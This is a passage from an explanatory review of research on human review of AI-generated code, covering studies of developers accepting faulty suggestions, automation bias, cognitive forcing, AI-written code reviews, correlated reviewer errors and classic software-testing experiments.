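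The same logs show that students sometimes edited a suggestion without fixing its security bugs. Students in the assisted group wrote 63% of their security bugs themselves, while 36% came from accepted suggestions. Suggestions they left unchanged accounted for 16 of those 36 percentage points, and suggestions they modified, for example by renaming a variable, accounted for the other 20. Such edits make the code look reviewed but may leave its logic unchanged.

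Perry and colleagues counted how often participants copied the assistant's output, which is a looser measure because it also includes good output. In the database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of what the assistant produced, and those with experience copied 6.7%. In the signing task, the figures were 15.0% and 16.7%. Security experience may make people more selective in some areas, but it did not in the signing task.

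### Scientists whose checks failed

These experiments gave people tasks they would not otherwise have done. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, instead looked at code that researchers at the University of Michigan wanted for their own work. She surveyed 199 of them in May 2024, interviewed 14, and read logs of conversations with assistants that some interviewees had shared. Most interviewees were confident that they could catch errors.

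Their most common check was to run the code and look at what came out. Several read it line by line, and four relied at least partly on the assistant's own explanation of it. Only two described an explicit approach to testing. The logs showed three cases in which a researcher missed something:

- **Signal processing.** A researcher asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the steps in the methods section of a scientific paper. The program smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been. It also had a block labelled as merging duplicate events that merged nothing. The researcher noticed neither problem until O'Brien asked about the code.
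- **An online experiment.** A researcher had two pieces of code for checking whether participants were paying attention and asked ChatGPT which to use. It recommended one for its style and error handling. But the two did different things when someone failed the check, since one told the person to turn up the volume and the other allowed up to two more attempts.
- **Overnight recording.** A researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of code that controlled a camera. The new version lacked the lines that turned the camera on. She found out the next day, when there was no data from the night.

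The signal-processing case shows that a written specification is not enough by itself. The methods section existed before the code and was precise enough to show that the smoothing window was wrong, but the researcher never turned it into an expected result and checked the program against it. In the camera case, the fault was in behaviour that the researcher had not asked to change. A list of expectations about the new feature would not have covered it unless the list also included what should stay the same.

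O'Brien did not set out to look for failures and says her study cannot estimate how often they happen. She suggests that her participants' confidence would be misplaced if they missed errors about as often as participants in the ChatGPT study did. The concern is reasonable, but both groups were small and they did different kinds of work.

Software professionals describe themselves as more suspicious. Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 of them between July 2023 and March 2024, including developers, team leads and security testers. They generally distrusted assistants' suggestions and said they checked them in similar ways to code written by people. The researchers did not measure how many faults these checks caught, and the scientists' confidence shows why people's own accounts are weak evidence of that. Klemmer and colleagues also cite the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who found that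 assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and that developers install packages registered under the invented names.

### Evidence on newer assistants

The acceptance figures above come from models of 2022 and 2023, so they cannot serve as estimates for the assistants of 2026, which write and test whole changes. Newer studies have not yet replaced these figures. The experiment with 44 professionals judged their finished solutions, and its main results do not report how many faulty suggestions they rejected. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them use assistants on security tasks. The researchers concluded that assistants still produce plausible code with incomplete security unless instructed otherwise. That finding is about the code, not how often developers accept it, and 15 people are too few for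 a reliable acceptance rate.

Data from real projects can show which changes people merged, but not directly which ones they should have rejected. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) uses 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents to study how people review security-related changes. To calculate how often reviewers accept faulty code from such data, researchers would also have to find the faults that reviewers missed. They could audit a sample of the merged changes, or plant known defects and count how many are accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* follows the code after it is merged and compares it with human-written changes in the same projects. Later repairs can reveal defects that reviewers missed, but only those that someone eventually noticed.

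The evidence is mixed. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones, which suggests that reviewers do object to some of the code. But *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* says that developers review a shrinking share of the changes that agents make. He and colleagues saw a similar decline at the company they studied. If nobody reviews a change, any defect that the automatic checks miss goes into the program.

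Careful review may remain just as valuable as models improve. In a hypothetical example, an older assistant produces 40 defective functions out of 100, and a developer misses 16 of them. A newer assistant produces only 10, but these may be the hardest to spot, so she might miss 6. She would then accept 60% of the defective functions instead of 40%, though far fewer defects would get through. If she also used the newer assistant to produce three times as much code, 18 defects would get through, slightly more than before. The outcome could be better if the remaining defects turn out to be easy to find.

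## How seeing the code first affects the reviewer's errors

The acceptance studies found that people often miss faults in generated code, but everyone in those studies saw the code, so the results cannot show whether seeing it caused some of the misses. Testing that requires comparing people who see an answer first with people who do not. The clearest such comparison comes from a task outside programming.

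### Anchoring and automation bias

**Anchoring** is the influence of a first-seen answer on a later judgment. It would explain why a developer who has just read `can_withdraw` tries amounts close to the balance but never thinks of a negative one, even if she is checking very carefully.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes it as following an automated system's recommendations without applying one's own perception and judgment, and notes that researchers have studied it extensively in medicine and aviation. A developer affected by automation bias might think to check a negative amount if she looked for missing cases, but she doesn't look because the function runs, the assistant has been right all week and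 its explanation reads well.

Both biases can affect the same review. Anchoring does not depend on who wrote the code, so it should also affect a reviewer who reads a colleague's work, but automation bias should be weaker if she believes a colleague wrote it.

Writing expectations first should also affect anchoring and automation bias differently. It protects the reviewer from anchoring because she hasn't yet seen an answer that could influence her judgment. It counters automation bias by making her do some of the checking before she has the chance to skip it. Once she opens the code, though, she can still defer to it and decide that her own expectation was wrong.

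Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people over-rely on AI because checking its advice takes effort. They say people form a general view of how competent the system is and follow its advice accordingly, rarely analysing each piece. This would explain why adding explanations often fails to help, since people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. The participants who told Kabir and colleagues that ChatGPT's thorough, readable answers had convinced them may have done the same.

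### Mistakes with other causes

Writing specifications and tests before reading the code does not prevent mistakes that come from a lack of time, skill or knowledge of the requirement. A developer with one hour to review ten pull requests will skip checks whichever order she works in. If she has never heard of SQL injection, she will not write an expectation about it.

Reviewers often seem to lack knowledge they need. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar named too little context and frequent task switching as key problems in code review. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were more willing to review a change if it had a limited scope, a rationale based on the project, evidence of testing beyond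 the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. The researchers call the work that falls to reviewers when these things are missing "reviewability debt". The survey recorded what reviewers said about their work and did not count missed defects, so it cannot show how many misses come from missing context and how many from bias.

Writing down what the code should do before reading it can make a developer notice what she doesn't know. When she tries to specify whether a customer with a balance of 100 may withdraw 101, she may realize that she has to ask the bank about overdrafts. But she learns the answer from the bank, and she could also have asked after reading the code.

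### Choosing before seeing the AI's choice

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people rely less on wrong advice when something makes them think before accepting it. They analysed results from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

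A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could still see the unrecognised ingredient in the picture and select it from the list. The fault in `can_withdraw` is similar, because the code contains nothing odd but leaves out a condition.

Each participant worked under two conditions, with twelve scored meals in each. The AI was wrong about three of the twelve. The conditions fell into three groups:

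- **No AI.** Participants saw only the picture and the lists.
- **Immediate advice.** They saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. In one version, they also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure.
- **Cognitive forcing.** This is a step built into a task that makes a person reason before accepting advice. In one version, participants made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

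The version in which participants chose first meets all the conditions for a prior commitment, since the answer came from the participant, before the advice, and the system recorded it. The results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove, were as follows:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
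| Same wrong choice as the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without advice chose correctly 49% of the time, while people who saw the advice immediately did so 8% of the time. Both groups judged the same meals, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. This is good evidence that seeing a wrong answer can cause mistakes that people would otherwise avoid. The comparison does not distinguish anchoring from automation bias, because no group was told that the same suggestions came from a person.

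Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the loss. It is unclear how much of this came from choosing first, because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three versions. In the version with a 30-second wait, people did not have to commit to an answer, although the researchers expected them to form a guess while they waited. The benefit may therefore have come from the extra time or thought, and recording an answer may have added nothing. However, the researchers cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they made their own choice before seeing an AI's recommendation.

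Choosing first probably did not stop people from abandoning correct answers. Participants who chose first did so under the same conditions as people with no AI, so about half of their initial choices should have been right on the meals where the AI was wrong. Across all three forcing versions, 27% of final answers on those meals were right. Unless the people who chose first did much better than those in the other two versions, some of them must have given up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

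Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, so the improvement on those added about five percentage points to overall accuracy, and participants appear to have lost most of that gain on the other meals. Based on the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% with immediate advice to about 67% with forcing. A developer whose expectation conflicts with correct code is in a better position than these participants because she can investigate before she decides, though investigating a false alarm takes time.

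Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, though these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people resisted wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least. Developers who are allowed to choose how they review code might therefore choose a less effective method.

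The size of the benefit depended on the person and the measure. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median by "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of the high group who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. In the low group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. Both groups improved significantly on the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing versions less than immediate advice, while the low group showed no such difference.

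### Forcing steps in writing tasks

Choosing an ingredient from a list is much simpler than judging a program. Checking a written answer is closer to reviewing code, because the reader has to find the wrong part of a longer text and may accept some of it while rejecting the rest.

Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people at a large company answer eight questions each about subjects such as vacation and health benefits. Participants had a reference document and an AI-suggested answer. Half the suggestions were hallucinations that sounded relevant but had no basis in the document. The researchers assigned each person to one of three forcing designs and used it for half of that person's questions. One design required participants to write their own answer before they saw the AI's.

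Hallucinations lowered the average quality score of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34. None of the forcing designs significantly reduced this loss, including the one in which people wrote first. But with only about 11 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants were also generally good at rejecting hallucinations. They used some of the AI's text in 92% of tasks when it was accurate and in 13% when it was not. The instructions had told them to check the AI's text against the document, which contained what they needed.

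Some participants wrote their own answer first and still submitted the AI's errors. One first wrote that they did not have the requested information. The AI then wrongly stated that a person had to sign up for a new employer's benefits, and the participant submitted a version of that claim. Others kept their own correct answer and added the AI's incorrect one, even when the two conflicted. A developer could similarly change her test until the code passes, but she would have to do so deliberately, because a failing test makes the conflict hard to overlook.

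Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested other forcing steps with 214 people on writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and tidying the minutes of a meeting. Participants saw an AI's plan for each task and the draft based on it. In three of the five tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button.

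People who looked for assumptions missed the planted errors least often, and people who considered what might change missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The paper recommends the question about assumptions, but in its statistical model, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the group that looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work accurately.

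All participants had read and rated the draft before the forcing step, so the experiment resembles reading the code and then pausing to think. It cannot show what would happen if people wrote down what they wanted before seeing the draft. But it is a reason not to assume that every extra thinking step will help.

None of these three experiments involved code review. A developer can test a program by running it on inputs she chooses, but the participants had no comparable way to test a meal or a set of minutes. She also has professional training and, usually, a stake in the result. But she has to judge how the code behaves on many inputs at once, and she has no list of ten possible faults to check.

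### Reading an AI's review before writing one's own

In a controlled study of code review, AI-written reviews redirected developers' attention and increased the number of minor issues they found, but not the number of serious ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a paper on agents that review code, and warn against trusting AI-written reviews too much.

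That study is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience, all but one of whom were working as professionals. The developers reviewed small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, in which the researchers had planted 48 quality issues. These included duplicated code, comments that did not match the code, and wrong logic. The researchers compared 24 reviews from each of three conditions:

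- Developers reviewed the code without help.
- They started from a review written by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to.
- They started from a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers told them it was automatically generated, although they had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those without help. They kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. But reviewers in both conditions reported a median of 50% of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. Planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found without help 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT found 1.6. ChatGPT's help mainly added minor comments, and it did not save time or make the reviewers more confident.

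The "high-severity" issues in this result are the planted ones, and most of them concerned maintainability. Only 22% in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs made the code behave wrongly. The study therefore provides limited evidence about the kind of defect that a written expectation would reveal.

ChatGPT's review also influenced where people looked. Developers without help commented on 484 different lines in total, and two people reviewing the same program often picked different places. Those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 lines and tended to stay near the ones it had flagged. These developers found hardly any planted issues beyond those in the review, so Tufano and colleagues conclude that it biased them.

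ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. A developer who finds half of all issues, regardless of which ones ChatGPT finds, should find half of the remaining 58%. Together with ChatGPT's 42%, that makes 71%, but the developers ended up with about 50%. The reviews may have discouraged them from looking for other issues, or ChatGPT may have found mostly easy issues that they would have found anyway. The second explanation accounts for the whole shortfall only if developers working alone would have found nearly everything ChatGPT found. This seems unlikely, so the reviews probably discouraged some searching.

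But the comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians and the groups were small. The study's statistical model is consistent with ChatGPT's review having either halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a planted issue.

When the review was complete, developers usually kept every planted issue in it, so following the review did no harm. This matters because review agents have improved. In tests by Yang and colleagues on known bugs from real projects, the share that the best agent caught in its first five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. The agents still did worse on large changes and on bugs that could be found only by looking beyond the changed code. They did much worse on a company's private projects, where reviewers more often need to know the project. If people mostly look where an agent points, these bugs may get little attention from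 either people or agents.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, some developers started with an automated review of the code, but all of them could see the code itself from the start. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a machine's answer influences where reviewers look, but it did not test whether reviewers find more when they write down their expectations before opening the code. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted her own comments, which would similarly have her record her own judgment first. Developers might resist this. At WirelessCar, they generally preferred a tool that showed an AI's review at the start to one that answered questions on request, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

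### What a correlation costs

If seeing the code makes a reviewer more likely to believe that what it does is correct, her errors will be correlated with the code's. For a behaviour with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to allow a withdrawal, we can calculate how many defects this hides with a short formula.

Let p be the share of cases in which the code is wrong, and q the share in which the reviewer's belief about the right answer is wrong. Let r be the correlation between these errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often. The share of cases in which both are wrong is then:

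P(both) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term, pq, is the overlap that chance alone would produce. For two yes-or-no events, the correlation r is defined as the actual overlap minus pq, divided by the product of the standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Solving for the actual overlap gives the formula.

Suppose the code is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer's belief is wrong in 30%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of cases. The square root in the formula is about 0.137, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 4.1 percentage points, and both are wrong in about 7.1% of cases. When both are wrong about a yes-or-no answer, they agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

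The table shows what this means for 1,000 cases, 100 of which the code gets wrong. A false alarm is a case where the code is right and the reviewer's belief is wrong.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Code errors exposed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 56 | 256 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 29 | 229 |
| 0.51, the highest possible here | 100 | 0 | 200 |

The reviewer is wrong in 300 of the 1,000 cases in every row, so her knowledge doesn't change. Yet a correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of code errors she exposes from 70 to 29. These error rates and correlations are examples, and a real reviewer's could be quite different.

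Independence is not enough to make a belief useful. A coin toss is completely independent of the code. If a reviewer used one to decide what each answer should be, she would expose about 50 of the 100 errors, but she would also object to about 450 of the 900 correct answers.

Reading the code first can make a reviewer more accurate. The code in this example is right 90% of the time, so reading it will probably help her correct some of her own mistakes. Suppose it reduces her error rate from 30% to 20% but raises the correlation between her errors and the code's from 0 to 0.3. She and the code are then both wrong in 5.6% of cases. She exposes 44 of the 100 errors instead of 70, but her false alarms fall from 270 to 144. Writing expectations first finds more errors in this example but produces many more disagreements to investigate. If each disagreement takes a long time to investigate and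 the errors are harmless, reading first could be the better choice.

Agreement between the code and the reviewer may hide fewer errors when a function returns something other than yes or no. For example, both can calculate interest incorrectly but arrive at different amounts, so comparing their answers will still reveal a problem. The formula gives the share of cases in which both are wrong, so for these functions it gives an upper limit on the errors that agreement can hide.

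### Why not looking does not ensure independence

The main objection to the third premise is that two people can make the same mistake without seeing each other's work. Software engineers encountered this problem with N-version programming, a method for making critical systems more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that programs developed independently will also fail independently.

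Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests. According to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, the individual versions were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Jack Ganssle, who edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*, quotes the original conclusion, which rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

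Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it, and explained that the experiment had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the likely benefit of a second version as additive, rather than multiplicative as it would be if failures were independent. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, they would fail together once in a million runs if their failures were independent. Correlated failures coincide more often, but two versions may still be safer than one.

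The experiment shows that reviewers cannot ensure that their errors are independent of an AI assistant's just by not looking at its code. It does not show how strongly the errors will be correlated, because all the programmers were people. An AI model may fail on different inputs from those people find difficult, though it may also fail on the same ones, since it learned from code that people wrote.

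Keeping the programmers further apart may not help much. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the faults that caused the shared failures. One reason to expect such failures is that some cases are harder than others for almost everyone.

For example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are hard. The code is wrong on 80 of these and the reviewer on 140. On the 800 easy cases, the code is wrong on 20 and the reviewer on 160. Their overall error rates are still 10% and 30%. If their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on 56 of the hard cases and 4 of the easy ones, or 60 in total. This is twice the 30 that overall independence would predict, even though the reviewer has never seen the code. She will expose 40 of the code's 100 errors instead of 70.

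An ambiguous requirement can have the same effect. Suppose the bank adds a rule that a customer may withdraw at most 500 a day. The bank means 500 in any 24-hour period, but the developer assumes that the limit resets at midnight. She writes a test that passes only if a customer who withdraws 500 at 23:55 can withdraw another 500 at 00:05. The assistant has misread the rule in the same way, so the code allows both withdrawals and her test passes, even though she wrote it before seeing the code.

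If the assistant had taken the rule to mean any 24 hours, the test would have failed and the developer would have learned that the rule has two readings. Writing expectations first can therefore expose an ambiguity when the developer's test and the assistant's code follow different readings. When both follow the same one, somebody else has to supply the missing information. A colleague who works from the same sentence may make the same assumption, so the developer would do better to ask someone at the bank about the example of the two withdrawals.

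## Experiments on tests and reading order with human-written code

Researchers were comparing ways of testing and reading code decades before AI assistants existed. In the experiments below, some reviewers read tests written by the code's author, some wrote tests while looking at the code, and others tested a program without seeing its code. None of the experiments had reviewers write down what the code should do before opening it and comparing.

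### Reading the author's tests first

Spadini and colleagues ran an online experiment on test-driven code review, the practice of reading a change's tests before its production code. Of the 92 developers who took part, 77 had at least two years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed one or two changes to JPacman, a small open-source Java game. The researchers had planted most of the nine bugs and five maintainability issues in the two changes. A typical bug was a wrong boundary check, and a typical maintainability issue was a misleading name, which makes code harder to work with but does not make a test fail.

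The software randomly assigned each review to one of three conditions, in which developers saw the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. In the first two conditions, they could switch between tests and production code as often as they liked. Reviews had no time limit.

| | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production bugs found | 28% | 33% | 28% |
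| Production maintainability issues found | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Test bugs found | 40% | 17% | – |
| Test maintainability issues found | 18% | 13% | – |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Developers who started with the tests found more than twice the share of test bugs, but less than half the share of maintainability issues in production code. Both differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for experience, time spent and which change each developer reviewed. The differences in production bugs, test maintainability issues and time were not significant. Two experienced reviewers, who did not know which condition each review came from, saw no difference in the quality of the comments.

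Developers who read the tests first found the same share of production bugs, the ones that matter most here, as developers who never saw the tests. Spadini and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit or harm. Its size is unclear, because the paper's text reports 154 reviews but the breakdown by condition adds up to 182.

The participants read the author's tests instead of writing their own, which differs considerably from prior commitment because they never had to work out an expected result. The tests also contained bugs, and even the developers who started with the tests missed 60% of these. The experiment therefore counts against reading the submitted tests first, as an easier substitute for writing expectations, in order to find more production bugs. It doesn't show what would happen if reviewers wrote the tests themselves.

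Spadini and colleagues also interviewed nine participants and surveyed 103 other developers. One respondent preferred to read the production code first, "form my own opinion of what should be tested", and only then look at the tests. Reading in this order keeps the reviewer's opinion independent of the author's choice of tests, but the opinion is still based on the code. Two interviewees saw an advantage in reading the tests first, because a reviewer who knows what the tests cover can look for paths they leave out, though the reviewer still has to think of those paths.

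### Writing tests during an inspection

Some reviewers did write tests in an experiment that Winkler, Biffl and Faderl report in *Investigating the Temporal Behavior of Defect Detection in Software Inspection*. In it, 41 master's students inspected a taxi management system. They had eight pages of requirements, an eight-page design document, about 1,400 lines of code and 24 use cases ranked by importance. A use case describes how someone uses a system to do something, such as order a taxi. The material contained 60 planted defects.

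In one condition, students followed the use cases through the documents and code and reported the defects they found, a method called usage-based reading. In the other, they also wrote test cases from the use cases as they went. Each of the two sessions lasted up to five hours and covered a different part of the system. The two conditions had 20 and 21 students in the first session and 21 and 20 in the second, which suggests that the students swapped methods.

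Writing tests brought no clear gain. Students in both conditions worked for about four and a half hours per session, so the test writers presumably had less time to search for defects. The test writers took an average of 17.6 minutes to report their first real defect in the first session, compared with 12.2 minutes for the others, and 17.4 minutes compared with 15.4 in the second. For critical and important defects, the overall effectiveness scores (in an unstated unit) were 16.9 with test writing and 18.9 without it, which was not a significant difference. Spadini and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing neither a large gain nor a large loss, which fits these numbers. Winkler and colleagues mention earlier studies of their own in which inspection with test writing did better than inspection alone.

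Writing tests may have had one benefit. In the second session, the test writers reported fewer false defects as time went on, while the other students reported more of them during the first two and a half hours. Winkler and colleagues suggest that thinking about how to test something helped students avoid false alarms, but they want to examine this result further. If the result holds, one of the main drawbacks of writing expectations would be smaller.

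These students came closer to writing expectations first than those who read an author's tests, since they wrote the tests themselves from a description of what users need. But they had the design and code at hand. In the second session, the test writers found defects faster than the other students for the first two hours. Winkler and colleagues think this may be because the test writers had started looking for defects first and writing the tests afterwards. If so, they did best when they moved furthest from writing expectations first. The scores also count only the defects that students reported while inspecting, but much of a test's value comes from running it.

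### Use cases and checklists

Students in both of these conditions worked from use cases, so the experiment does not show whether use cases themselves help. *An experimental comparison of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (2003) reports that reviewers who followed use cases found the faults most critical to users more effectively and efficiently than reviewers who followed a checklist.

A checklist names kinds of mistakes to look for, while a use case describes what the system should achieve. Use cases are therefore closer to a specification, but they are not always the better guide. For example, a checklist question about whether `can_withdraw` validates its inputs could lead a reviewer to try a negative amount, while a use case about a customer withdrawing cash probably would not.

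Reviewers in both groups had their guidance before reading and followed it instead of writing their own expectations. The result therefore suggests that the content of an expectation matters, but it doesn't show when to form one. Results for this kind of guidance also vary. Spadini and colleagues describe research on scenario-based reading, which gives inspectors more specific instructions than a typical checklist. The original study found that it helped people inspect requirements. Some replications confirmed this, but two contradicted it.

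### Testing with and without the code

The experiments closest to writing specifications and tests before looking at the code compared testers who could see the code with testers who could not. A tester who works only from the specification chooses her inputs without any influence from the code.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared two ways of testing code and one way of reading it. The participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who averaged ten years' experience, and two groups of University of Maryland students, one of 29 and one of 13. Each person examined three small programs, using a different method for each.

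Participants using **specification-based testing** had the specification and could run the program, but did not see its code. They divided the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tried values from each group and at the boundaries. For `can_withdraw` with a balance of 100, the groups would be amounts of zero or less, from 1 to 100, and above 100. Testing each group would expose the defect.

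For **code-based testing**, participants started with the code and a description of the input format, but no specification. They chose inputs until they had run all or nearly all of the program's statements. They then received the specification and compared their collected output with it. In `can_withdraw`, a single withdrawal of 30 runs every statement, so a tester could reach this target without noticing the defect.

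The professionals found an average of 1.11 more faults per program with specification-based testing than with code-based testing (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.70). Code-based testing also did worst in the larger student group, while the smaller group showed no difference between methods. Across all groups, code-based testers found fewer faults of omission, in which the programmer has left something out, such as the missing condition in `can_withdraw`. When they tested a program, 44% of them found no such faults.

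This could mean that seeing the code first misleads testers. But the code-based testers also had no specification when they chose their inputs, so they did not know what the program was supposed to do. Two older experiments help separate these explanations. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, describe a 1976 experiment by Hetzel and a 1978 experiment by Myers. In both, some testers worked from the specification alone and others had the specification and the code. Neither experiment showed a significant difference in how many faults the two groups found.

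In the older experiments, testers who had the specification did about as well whether or not they could see the code. The disadvantage in Basili and Selby's experiment may therefore have come mostly from lacking the specification. If so, a developer who reads both the bank's rule and the code might choose tests as good as those of a developer who reads only the rule.

The older experiments are too weak to establish this. Myers had only 16 testers in each of the two groups and did not assign them at random. The testers who saw the code also knew the programming language better, which could have hidden a benefit of not seeing the code. In Hetzel's experiment, the testers with access to the code also had to try to run every statement, so they had a different goal as well as more information.

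### Failures that testers saw and missed

Testers in all three experiments often failed to notice wrong results that their own tests had produced. Hetzel's participants noticed only about half of the failures they triggered, and Myers's participants also overlooked many. In Basili and Selby's experiment, testers reported 70.3% of the faults visible in the program's output.

Among the professionals, specification-based testers reported 18.5 percentage points more of these visible faults than code-based testers. Better inputs cannot easily explain this gap, because the comparison includes only faults that the inputs revealed. The specification-based testers may have had a clearer idea of the right result when they ran the program. The code-based testers had to work it out later, with the actual output in front of them. Myers's rule would predict this gap, but the larger student group did not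 show it.

The procedure Basili and Selby describe did not require anyone to write down expected outputs. The experiment therefore shows how much testers can miss when they compare results by eye, but not how much writing down the expected outputs would help. An executable test avoids this problem by comparing results automatically, whether the developer wrote it before or after reading the code.

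### Describing the code before comparing it

The third method in Basili and Selby's experiment was **code reading by stepwise abstraction**. Without running the code, the reader works out what each small part of a program does and combines these descriptions until she has one for the whole program. She then compares that description with the official specification.

For `can_withdraw`, she would proceed as follows:

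1. The first statement subtracts the amount from the balance.
2. The second returns True if the result is zero or more, and otherwise False.
3. Together, they return True exactly when the amount is no greater than the balance.
4. The bank's rule also requires the amount to be greater than zero, so the two descriptions differ.

She finds the defect without having to think of a negative amount, which she would need to do if she were listing expected results. Stepwise abstraction reverses the order of prior commitment, with the reader first recording what the code does instead of what it should do. In both methods, the reader keeps the two descriptions separate and then compares them. Stepwise abstraction depends on an exact description, since a reader who wrote "checks that the customer has enough money" would see no conflict with the bank's rule.

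The professionals found the most faults with this method, even though they had mainly used specification-based testing at work and the programs had no comments. They found 1.24 more faults per program than the average for the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), and 1.49 more per hour. Readers' estimates of the share of faults they had found correlated strongly with the true share (0.79), while specification-based testers' estimates showed no correlation. A developer whose tests, written before looking at the code, all pass may have little idea of what those tests missed.

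The results from other groups were less favourable to reading:

| Participants | Reading compared with testing | Specification-based compared with code-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 39 students and professionals | Reading found fewer faults | No significant difference |
| Myers, 59 IBM developers | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Basili and Selby, 29 students | Reading matched specification-based testing and beat code-based testing | Specification-based found more |
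| Basili and Selby, 13 students | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Basili and Selby, 32 professionals | Reading found the most | Specification-based found more |

The methods in the table differ in some details. Myers's readers worked in teams of three and did not use stepwise abstraction. Hetzel's readers used a method very similar to Basili and Selby's, yet did worse than his testers. Training may partly explain this, because Basili and Selby's professionals had a four-hour tutorial and practice exercises, while Hetzel's participants had an introduction but no practice. The programs and the people also differed. Lott and Rombach emphasize that such experiments are difficult to compare.

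Even the professionals' results do not show that the separation itself helped. Basili and Selby gave the readers the specification together with the code, so they could have read it first and let it influence their descriptions. Reading and testing also differ in which faults they can find, since someone who reads a whole program can find any fault in it, while a tester can find only those that her inputs reveal. To test the separation, researchers could use the same program and specification for every reader, but show some of them the specification only after they had written their descriptions.

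### Reviewers find more in what they read first

Most review tools list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether a file's place in the list affects how many defects reviewers find. They asked 106 people to review a change containing five files of similar size, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the two defective files for about half the participants.

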